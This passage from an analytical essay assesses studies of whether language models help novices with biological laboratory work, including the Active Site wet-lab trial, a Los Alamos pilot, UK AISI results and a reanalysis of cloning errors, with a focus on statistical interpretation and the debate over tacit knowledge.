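Reflection AI regards the result as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, though it acknowledges the small sample and the outlier. Even that claim seems too strong, since the whole difference depends on a couple of people. Any real difference may also come from refusals rather than knowledge, because Beam refused far more high-risk requests than Kimi K3 in a separate test.

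Reflection AI also concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't show this because it had no internet-only group to indicate how participants would have scored without a model. The low scores do suggest that most novices can't write a workable plan in five hours with either model. But one of the 20 participants did much better than the rest, and the trial was too small to establish whether such people are rare.

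The choice between total and added uplift depends on the decision. Added uplift is relevant to a decision about a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if anyone can already download one that gives similar help. Governments that want to know how much easier misuse has become since language models appeared need total uplift. A developer that relies only on added uplift may overlook a gradual increase. If each of five successive models raises scores by 20% over the one before, no single increase stands out, but together they raise scores by a factor of about 2.5.

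### What outsiders can't check

The control group for Mythos Preview had six people, so a 30-point change in one person's score would have moved the group's average by five points. Outsiders could examine how much this matters if they had every participant's score and some information about their backgrounds. RAND published the score of every plan, and OpenAI published raw data with its results.

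The rubrics are harder to share. Without them, a biologist outside the company can't judge whether the critical failures are really critical, whether sound but unusual approaches lose marks, or whether a score of 0.64 is close to a workable plan. No one can compare results across developers either, because each uses its own tasks and marking. In Reflection AI's trial, a single expert applied the rubric, and the rubric's designers had left out several key elements so that it wouldn't be hazardous if it leaked. An incomplete plan could therefore have received a full score, and anyone who got the missing elements right received no credit for them.

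Confidential marking also makes it hard to tell whether graders reward the way language models write. OpenAI noticed that answers by people with GPT-4 were longer and contained more relevant details, but it couldn't tell whether those people had found more information or just written more of it down. Hiding who used a model from graders doesn't solve this problem, because they still see the extra text.

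These limits matter because developers rely heavily on people's judgements of what models can do. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic had based its assessment of the model's risk mostly on models' failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. A regulator or independent institute could check such judgements by having its own specialists re-mark a sample of the plans under the same confidentiality rules, so that nothing hazardous is published.

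## Trials with novices in a real laboratory

A score for a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. To find out, researchers have to have novices attempt the task in a laboratory, and few have done so. According to Hong and colleagues, the public hands-on studies before theirs were short or had no more than ten participants.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

One of those small studies took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly split them into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, while the other also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers encouraged the ChatGPT group to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a report.

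All participants were asked to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it, a harmless task that is common in biological research. The work took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Participants worked separately while staff watched, and each had up to two attempts. An instrument then tested their samples for the protein.

| Result | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
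|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first row, the success rate was three times as high with ChatGPT, but a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if ChatGPT made no difference. With groups of five, only a difference of four or more people would have been statistically significant. In the other two rows, the gap is only one person. The last row matters most because Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as finding the protein, and one person in each group finished the work without producing a detectable amount.

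The staff also helped people who were stuck. Experts gave brief guidance before a second attempt, for example, and might help someone write another prompt. The results after two attempts therefore don't show what novices can do by themselves. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the task was also too easy to reveal much uplift, because most of the control group finished it, but they caution that the help makes this uncertain.

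Splitting the task into days showed where people got stuck. Of the six first attempts that failed, five failed on the second day, and everyone who reached the third day completed it. The researchers recommend that future trials let participants try every part of a task, even if they failed the previous one.

Some of the most useful findings came from watching the volunteers. In an early version of the study, they used a version of ChatGPT that could process images and audio. They found the spoken and visual help distracting and mostly relied on text, though the team had expected these features to suit beginners. The model also gave repeated instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

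Romero-Severson and colleagues consider such observations as important as the success rates. They argue that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing for statistical significance. That is a sensible aim for a trial with ten participants, but a government or developer that wants to know how much a model helps needs a larger trial.

### How the Active Site trial worked

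Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. METR (2026) says that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A METR researcher was a senior author of the study. The Frontier Model Forum and two charitable funders funded the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

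The participants were adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They averaged about 5 points out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. But most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, so they were new to laboratory work but not to science. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at one of the main tasks, so a group closer to the general public might have done worse.

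Everyone had safety training and a four-hour general introduction to language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the internet-only group. The statistician used a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody influenced the assignment.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, and attempted five tasks:

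| Task | What it involves | Part of the core sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | Measuring very small volumes accurately | No (warm-up) |
| Cell culture | Keeping cells alive and growing | Yes |
| Molecular cloning | Joining pieces of DNA | Yes |
| Virus production | Making a harmless stand-in for a virus of concern | Yes |
| RNA quantification | Measuring how much of a certain RNA a sample contains | No (follow-up) |

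For each task, the team gave participants a goal but no protocol. They had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked and work on several tasks at once, with some restrictions. They had to start with pipetting, but could move on after ten days even if they hadn't reached the required standard. They had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, and RNA quantification only became available at session 23.

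For safety, the team used low-risk materials and deliberately left the tasks unconnected. The stand-in virus can't reproduce by itself.

People in the internet-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the team blocked email, messaging and all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block hazardous biological content. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the end of the trial, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the results mostly reflect models from the first half of 2025.

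Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes, and the team mixed samples from both groups before measuring them. The main outcomes were physical quantities, such as the share of cells still alive, so graders could not be swayed by a model's fluent writing, as they might be in a trial of written plans. The analysts also wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group.

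Participants knew which group they were in, which could still have affected how hard they tried. Some in the internet-only group might also have used AI elsewhere. In an exit survey, four of them admitted using an AI tool during the study, two only once. Excluding these four did not change any conclusions.

### Completion of the tasks

Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. Success at each task was a secondary outcome. Without advance registration, researchers who measure many things can pick out whichever difference happens to look impressive.

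| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
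| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on cloning and on the core sequence as a whole, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

For the core sequence, the difference in percentage points is more informative than the very uncertain risk ratio. The interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9, so the data fit poorly with these models having enabled an extra 10 or 15 in every 100 such novices to finish. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find.

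Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that few people finished because the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. More people finished than this calculation predicts. For the internet-only group, it gives 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118, or about 1.2%, which is one person out of 76, but five finished. For the group with models, it predicts one or two people, and four finished. Some of the excess follows from the rules, because anyone who succeeded at virus production had already succeeded at cell culture. The rest suggests that the same few people did well at everything. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on how many unusually capable beginners were in each group.

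Completing the core sequence also depended on cloning. Of the 14 people with models who succeeded at virus production, only four completed the sequence, compared with five of the nine in the internet-only group. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but they illustrate how a group could do better at virus production and still have fewer people complete the sequence.

### Cell culture

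The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team wanted to know whether models help, so it chose in advance a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit but not a harm. The more common two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.1.

The difference is statistically significant among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance requirement, which for nearly everyone meant at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of these, 79.7% succeeded with models (51 of 64) and 62.5% without (40 of 64; P = 0.025). The team had planned this supporting analysis in advance. It estimates the effect on people who persist, who may be the most relevant to misuse.

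The subset has a weakness because people were assigned to groups at random but did not drop out at random. If using models led some struggling people to stay, or frustrated others into leaving, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. About the same number dropped out or fell short in each group (13 with models and 12 without), which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. A two-sided test would also put the P value at about 0.05. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each task measures a separate skill. With a standard correction for four tasks, the threshold would be 0.0125, and the result would not meet it.

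People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11 days (P = 0.02). The team counted anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole 53 days of the study, so the six-day difference partly reflects the higher success rate among people with models. Half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. Participants also divided their time between tasks, so those who succeeded earlier may have done so partly because they gave cell culture priority.

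Together, these results make a moderate benefit in cell culture likely but not certain. It may be more surprising that over half of the novices in the control group managed cell culture with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge.

The team also tested whether the benefit of using models for cell culture depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of language models, and found no sign that it did. But even the overall effect was hard to detect, so the trial could easily have missed differences between subgroups.

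### Partial progress

Someone who completes most of a procedure and fails at the end has learned more than someone who never starts, but the main results count both as failures. The team had therefore registered an intermediate milestone for each task.

| Task | Reached the milestone with models | Reached it with internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 0.099 |
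| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 0.307 |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 0.607 |
| RNA quantification | 18.2% | 9.2% | 0.084 |

People with models were ahead on three of the four, again without a significant difference. The virus-production milestone is a poor measure of partial progress because it used a different criterion from the final test, and more people with models passed the test (14) than reached the milestone (10). After the study, the team lowered the threshold for final success to a fifth of its original value, to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials provided. It did this before learning who had been in which group, so it could not have chosen the threshold to favour either one.

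The team then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, with five in cell culture, seven in cloning, five in virus production and five in RNA quantification. For 21 of the 22, the share of people who completed the step was larger among those with models than among those without. The exception was the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary for general readers gives the count as 16 out of 17. It doesn't list the steps but names the same exception, so the two counts probably describe the same pattern, with the work divided into different numbers of steps.

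The group with models led at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are far from independent. If each step were an independent coin toss, a result at least that lopsided in favour of the models would occur about once in 180,000 tries. But anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. If a few more people with models had started each task and everyone then dropped out at the same rate, the group with models would have led at every step. The first step also only required participants to report that they had started.

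Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that takes this order into account to estimate, for each task, the probability that access to AI made people more likely to get further. The estimates range from 81% to 96%, so for the task with the weakest result there is still a 19% chance that AI made no difference or held people back. Some of the steps may also have been too easy to pass. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that the trial had counted 56 participants with AI access as having requested the correct materials for cloning, but only 33 of them had selected the right ones for their last attempt. A group's lead at that step is therefore weak evidence that its members understood the task better.

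### The pooled estimate

The later analysis that pooled all five tasks gave a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), the trial's most quoted number in favour of uplift. This is a prediction that a typical person would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed with models as without them on a hypothetical new task similar to those five.

For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that the effect is positive. Active Site's summary rounds this interval to 0.69 to 2.4 and describes it as the uplift for an average novice. The observed ratio was 0.79, in the opposite direction. The estimated and observed ratios can differ because the analysis uses everyone's results on all the tasks, so it depends much less on the nine people who finished. That makes the estimate more stable, but a benefit in cell culture also raises the estimate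 for the whole sequence, even if models didn't help with cloning.

The table below separates the team's planned analyses from those it added later. Later analyses give researchers more freedom to choose a method after seeing the data, though planned ones can also be wrong.

| Analysis | When the team chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core sequence | Before the trial | No significant difference |
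| Success at individual tasks | Before the trial | No significant difference |
| Milestones | Before the trial | No significant difference |
| Success among regular attenders | Before seeing who was in which group | Significant for cell culture only |
| Time to success | Before seeing who was in which group, as an exploratory analysis | Cell culture about six days sooner |
| Progress through 22 steps | Exploratory, outside the planned outcomes | People with models ahead at 21 |
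| Pooled estimate for a typical task | After seeing how few people succeeded | 1.42 times the success rate, uncertain |

Most of the evidence for uplift is in the lower half of the table. It points fairly consistently to a modest benefit, but much of it comes from the same people and overlapping measurements, so the analyses don't confirm one another as separate trials would. The data support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

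### From separate tasks to a whole project

Some features of the trial made the work easier than it might be for a novice elsewhere. Participants had a working laboratory with the right materials somewhere in its inventory, and the cloning task was simpler than much real cloning. Active Site notes that its stand-in is generally considered easier to produce than some disease-causing viruses. The success rates therefore don't estimate how often a beginner could complete a real project.

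Other features of the trial made the work harder. Participants could work only four hours a day, and the team didn't let them study the tasks at home. They also couldn't ask another person for advice. Someone with a strong motive might work for a year instead of eight weeks, and could pay for help.

These features affected both groups, so they don't necessarily bias the comparison, but they could change how much a model adds. With more time, the internet-only group might have caught up, or people with models might have turned their early progress into more finished tasks. The published results don't show which would have happened. METR considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

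The order of the tasks also makes them hard to compare, because participants chose how to divide their time. Someone who succeeded early at cell culture had more sessions left for virus production, so a benefit in one task could raise success in another even if the models gave no useful advice on the second. Hong and colleagues warn that the trial can't separate such effects from the difficulty of each task. Random assignment still makes the overall comparison fair, but the difference on an individual task doesn't measure only the quality of the models' advice on that task.

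METR also points out that the trial covers only one of the situations that worry biosecurity researchers, a novice trying to carry out established procedures. A team of experts might benefit from a model in quite different ways. The trial's most lasting result may be the performance of its control group. Before 2026, people disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, so they couldn't say how much room there was for models to help.

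### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has also studied novices. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two results that don't contradict Active Site's trial, though they sound much stronger.

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for viral recovery, which means obtaining a live virus from genetic material. People who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

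Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". That would be true only if feasible protocols were very rare without a model. AISI doesn't give the success rates, and the same odds ratio could describe very different results:

| Success with internet alone | Success with a model, if the odds ratio is 4.7 | Risk ratio |
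|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI doesn't give the number of participants either. If AISI calculated its confidence interval in the standard way, an interval that narrow would require at least about 130 protocols in each group, though one person may have written several. That would make AISI's trial larger than the plan-writing trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its result is much clearer than most of theirs.

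AISI tested a selection of protocols written by models in a real laboratory, to check whether its marking scheme predicted what would work. The novices didn't carry out their own protocols, although Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, which could suggest that they did. The scheme awards up to ten points, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. These laboratory tests give AISI's scores a firmer basis than those of a trial in which nobody tries out any of the plans. But they don't show that the novices could have followed their own protocols, and a "feasible" protocol may still contain mistakes that would cause a beginner to fail.

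AISI also reports that novices with a language model completed difficult laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It doesn't describe the tasks, say how many people took part or mention a control group. Without one, the result doesn't rule out that the novices would have done as well with no model. In the Active Site trial, 42 people succeeded at cell culture with only the internet, and five of that group completed the whole core sequence.

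The link between model use and success is also hard to interpret. People who are more motivated, or who have got far enough to have detailed questions, might use a model more and succeed more often even if the model didn't help them. Hong and colleagues found no significant link in cell culture, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

AISI has also tested models on questions closer to those a beginner might ask. The questions combined photographs with text imitating a novice who wanted advice on a typical laboratory problem, such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading. Until mid-2025, models gave much worse answers than experts, who scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of questions. Models then overtook the experts. This benchmark avoids the usual problem of questions phrased in experts' vocabulary. But the questions didn't come from real novices, who might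 fail to notice that anything was wrong or to take a useful photograph.

In one of AISI's tests, models could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to complete a DNA design from start to finish, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order. This is consistent with Active Site's results, in which cloning was the only one of five tasks where people with models had a lower success rate than people without them.

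### Details available to other researchers

Hong and colleagues published their registered plans, analysis code and randomization program. Their paper also gives the success criteria, the rules for internet access and the list of models, so another team could run a very similar trial with newer models. An advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity and virology assessed the risks of publication beforehand. Romero-Severson and colleagues published each participant's result for each day, so readers can see that an instrument confirmed only three successes against two.

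AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and says it aims to release more of its laboratory results. Without describing the tasks, it could publish the number of participants, the success rates and whether there was a control group. That would be enough to tell whether its laboratory studies found that AI made novices more likely to succeed, or only that novices succeeded while using it.

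The published laboratory evidence is already old by AI standards. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still analysing transcripts from the 2025 trial, and they described trials with more advanced models as future work. METR has called for a new trial about every six months. It notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants.

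## Why benchmark scores and laboratory results differ

Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with models in the Active Site trial would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues report that the actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Both groups did worse than predicted, so the work was harder than people had thought, but the models also didn't provide the advantage that forecasters expected.

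There are three common explanations for why models that outscore virologists on written tests gave beginners little help. Laboratory work may depend on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't pass on, novices may be bad at using chatbots, or the chatbots' advice may have been wrong. More than one can be true. Newer models may give better advice but can't give novices manual skill, so how much more they help depends on which explanations are right. Chance may also account for part of the gap, because the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

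### What the trial's planners expected

To decide how many people to recruit, Hong and colleagues estimated beforehand how often each group would succeed at each core task. Their estimates can be compared with the results:

| Task | Expected gain from models | Observed gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 5 points (53% to 58%) | 13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 27 points (58.5% to 85.5%) | −2.8 points | −14.9 to 9.2 |
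| Virus production | 21 points (42% to 63%) | 6.3 points | −5.2 to 17.8 |

They expected models to help little with cell culture, which depends on manual skill and visual judgement, and a lot with cloning, which includes a DNA sequence problem that can be solved on a computer. The results were the opposite. The expected gain in cloning is far outside the confidence interval, so chance is unlikely to explain that shortfall.

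This doesn't fit well with the view that models failed to help mainly because they can't teach hands-on skill. If that were the main reason, models should have done well with cloning, which is more like a puzzle, and badly with cell culture. Active Site also sees signs that models helped with tasks involving tacit knowledge. The comparison isn't conclusive, because cloning also involves bench work and participants chose how to divide their time between tasks.

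Hands-on difficulty could also make a real benefit hard to detect. Suppose half of the people without a model plan a task correctly, and one in ten of those completes it at the bench, so 5 in 100 succeed. If a model gave everyone a correct plan, 10 in 100 would succeed. The success rate would double, but a trial of this size would record only about eight successes with the model and four without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

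### Hands-on skill

In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what a healthy cell looks like, better than text does. That is plausible, but the survey compared YouTube with each model separately, and participants divided their use among models from OpenAI (about 42% of the text produced), Google (33%) and Anthropic (26%). If 40 people had chosen YouTube and 20 each had chosen ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, YouTube would have come first even though 60 people preferred a chatbot.

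YouTube's popularity is also evidence against the idea that people can only learn hands-on skills from each other in person. If videos helped most, they can teach much of the know-how. Both groups could watch them, so there was less for the models to add.

In the internet-only group, participants who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture. Their odds of success were 1.62 times as high for each standard deviation of extra searching, which is roughly the typical difference between participants (confidence interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the group with models, the factor was 1.08 (0.52 to 2.30). A chatbot may be able to replace some of the videos, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups.

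Pipetting, the warm-up task, is almost purely manual, and about four in five people in each group reached the required standard without a teacher. People with models needed a median of five attempts, compared with eight in the internet-only group. Half of the model group had succeeded after about two days, and half of the internet-only group after three. The difference in speed was significant in one statistical test (P = 0.016) but not in another, which compares average times over the whole study (P = 0.36). The models gave at most a small head start, but this suggests that written advice can be of some use for manual work.

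AI can also speed up planning more than experiments for people who already have the skills. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey may overrepresent frequent AI users, because its participants came from online panels. Trained scientists presumably lack time, money or equipment rather than basic technique. So even if AI helps more on paper than in the laboratory, a lack of hands-on skill may not be the cause.

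### How participants used the models

The result of a laboratory trial depends on both what a model can do and how well people use it. METR points out that the result may understate a model's abilities because many participants are slow to learn to use it well. This is a reasonable suspicion, since models working alone had often scored higher on written questions than novices using them.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Some barely used them, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Hong and colleagues examined whether this variation mattered.

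In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models. This is the most quoted sign of poor use, because a photograph seems an obvious way to ask whether something looks right, and people who didn't send one may have got less help than the model could give. The records from Claude didn't include files, so some of the 40% may have sent photographs to Claude.

It also isn't clear that images helped. The number of images a person uploaded did not predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52), though the interval allows a moderate effect in either direction. METR says the missing images could be a sign of unskilled use, but thinks more data is needed to know whether they matter.

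Heavier use did not clearly predict success either. For each standard deviation of extra tokens per session, the odds of succeeding at cell culture rose by a factor of 1.39 (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For someone with the group's average chance of 69%, that would be a rise to about 75%, but anything from 61% to 86% fits the data. Hong and colleagues' statement that heavier users "did not perform better" is therefore too strong. The best estimate is that they did slightly better, but it is too uncertain to show whether they did.

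Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. Motivated people might both use AI more and succeed more often, even if the AI didn't help them. But people whose cells keep dying also have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. A long answer also counts as more use than a short one, even if nobody reads it.

In the trial, participants with more experience of language models did not appear to get more out of them, which is evidence against unskilled use being the main problem. Among participants with models, the odds of success at cell culture were slightly lower for those who reported more previous experience (odds ratio 0.78, confidence interval 0.46 to 1.31). This evidence is weak because the interval is wide and participants rated their own experience. Someone who has used a chatbot mainly for essays may also be no better than a beginner at describing a failed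 experiment. All participants had four hours of training before the trial, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

Between week 2 and week 8, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the users were disappointed with the models in particular, not just worn down by hard tasks.

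Their interpretation seems right, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct. Users would lose faith in a model if it gave bad advice, if they didn't know how to question it, or if they couldn't carry out its good advice. Participants were also doing different work by week 8. In week 2 many had just finished pipetting, but later they faced tasks that most people failed. The internet-only group had no chance to be disappointed by models, so its growing faith in them is not evidence about their quality.

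Participants' opinions of the models also don't measure performance. The group with models finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, even as its members came to doubt that the models were useful.

Participants decided how to use the models, so none of these observations compares skilled with unskilled use under otherwise equal conditions. The evidence that novices used the models poorly is therefore stronger for written questions, where researchers could score the model alone on the same task.

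### Wrong advice at one step

Hong and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that models often gave wrong answers about cloning. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at one part of the cloning task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them before doing any bench work.

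The team chose this step because all later steps depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to answer correctly, and participants' notebooks recorded what they had done. The step is a good place to look for bad advice because it requires no hands-on skill. But the findings may not apply to the models' advice on cell culture or virus production.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people requested several pieces, and the trial counted a request as correct if it included the right ones. Under a literal reading of that rule, someone who requested the whole set would pass. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the notebooks for the pieces each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 33 people had used the right pieces, and 29 of those had also used a method that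 could work. Twelve people completed the task.

| Outcome for the 77 people with models | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | not counted separately | 4 |
| Passed these checks but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original coding, 44 of the 65 people who failed had apparently made the right choice first, which would have strongly suggested that bench work was the obstacle. In the recount, 17 had made the right choice and 31 had attempted something that could not have worked.

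The recount also changes the estimate of how hard the bench work was. The success rate at the bench is the number who succeeded divided by the number who had a chance to:

original coding: 12 / 56 = 21%

recount: 12 / 29 = 41%

Of the 56 people in the first calculation, 23 used the wrong pieces and four used the wrong method. Those 27 would have failed however good their technique was. Counting them as bench failures makes the bench work look about twice as hard as it was for people with a workable plan.

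Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%. The caution is necessary because 41% would not necessarily have succeeded if models had given everyone the right answer. The 29 people with a correct plan arrived at it themselves rather than by random assignment. They may have been more careful, asked better questions or understood more biology, and the same qualities would help at the bench. The trial gave other signs that a few people did well at everything.

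Suppose the other 31 people who requested materials had also had a workable plan. If they were as good at the bench as the 29 who did, about 13 more would have succeeded, for a total of 25 out of 60. If none of them could have managed the bench work, the total would still be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The true figure is probably between the two, but we can't tell where from the recount. The 41% success rate among people who found the right plan by themselves is also imprecise. It comes from only 29 people and has a confidence interval from about 26% to 59%.

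Counting only the last attempt adds some uncertainty. A participant who failed at the bench with the right pieces and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly, which would make the bench work look easier than it was. Others may have found the right plan in the final days and run out of time, which would make the bench work look harder than it was.

A participant could also have made a wrong choice after ignoring a correct answer or leaving out information that the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models were frequently wrong, so bad advice is a likely cause in many cases. But a wrong answer to a badly worded question is partly the user's failure and partly the model's, so the second and third explanations overlap.

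That overlap may also be why benchmark scores did little to predict the models' trouble with a cloning problem in the trial. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems. Benchmark questions include the relevant details, which a novice may leave out.

Explaining the lack of uplift also requires comparing the recount for the group with models to the internet-only group, which faced the same choice. Fourteen of that group's 76 members completed the cloning task without AI. If its members chose wrongly about as often as the people with models, bad advice would explain why access to models brought no advantage, but it wouldn't mean that the models held people back.

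Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, and they cope much better with poorly worded prompts, so the team expects that new trials could find more uplift. This seems likely for the computer-based part of cloning, where wrong choices stopped more people than the bench work did. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed, and better advice about which pieces to use would not have helped them.

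### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People were debating whether hands-on skill is a serious barrier before chatbots existed. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argued that it is a weak one. They distinguish basic technique, which a person can acquire with practice, from expert judgement, which can take years to develop and usually requires a mentor. They accept that novices lack expert judgement, but argue that somebody might do harm without it. If so, treating all know-how as one obstacle makes it seem harder to overcome than it is.

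The SecureBio scientists cite as evidence the large number of people who have learned to do laboratory work. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering organisms. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and teenagers have done experiments at home. The scientists also draw on their own experience, about 60 years in total.

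These figures show that basic competence is common, but most of the people they describe had teachers, a working laboratory and other students to ask, so the figures are weak evidence of how someone would do alone. The amateurs are closer to that situation, but there is no count of those who tried and gave up. Mak worked on both this essay and the reanalysis of the trial, so the two are not independent judgements on tacit knowledge, although the reanalysis uses its own data.

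In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of weapons programmes. In one Soviet case, a production plant received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had developed a weapon. The plant's staff couldn't produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and the whole process took five years. Part of the difficulty was adapting the procedure to local equipment and conditions. She says some of the necessary know-how belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and is lost when the team breaks up. An article from the University of Cambridge also draws on past programmes, and calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

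Case studies like this cover years of real work by trained people, which an eight-week trial can't do. The Soviet plant's staff were better qualified than any group of novices, and instructions were still not enough. But the plant worked on industrial production, and a small laboratory task may need much less unwritten knowledge. The staff also had documents rather than an assistant that could answer questions. There are only a handful of these historical programmes, most of them secret and all of them unusual, so they can't show how often inexperience would stop someone today.

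Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that users without expertise can't judge whether AI advice is correct. The recount supports this, since 31 people went ahead with a choice of pieces or method that couldn't work. This problem shrinks as the advice improves, because these users are misled only when the advice is wrong. Her other point, that even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory skill, doesn't depend on how good the model is.

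*Tacit Knowledge*, by Olvera, relies mainly on interviews with scientists. They describe biology as closer to an apprenticeship than to book learning, with people improving by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. Olvera also cites a wealthy cult whose biological attack failed even though its members included trained specialists. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the article exaggerated, that most of the handling takes only ordinary coordination, and that the cult had been exceptionally incompetent.

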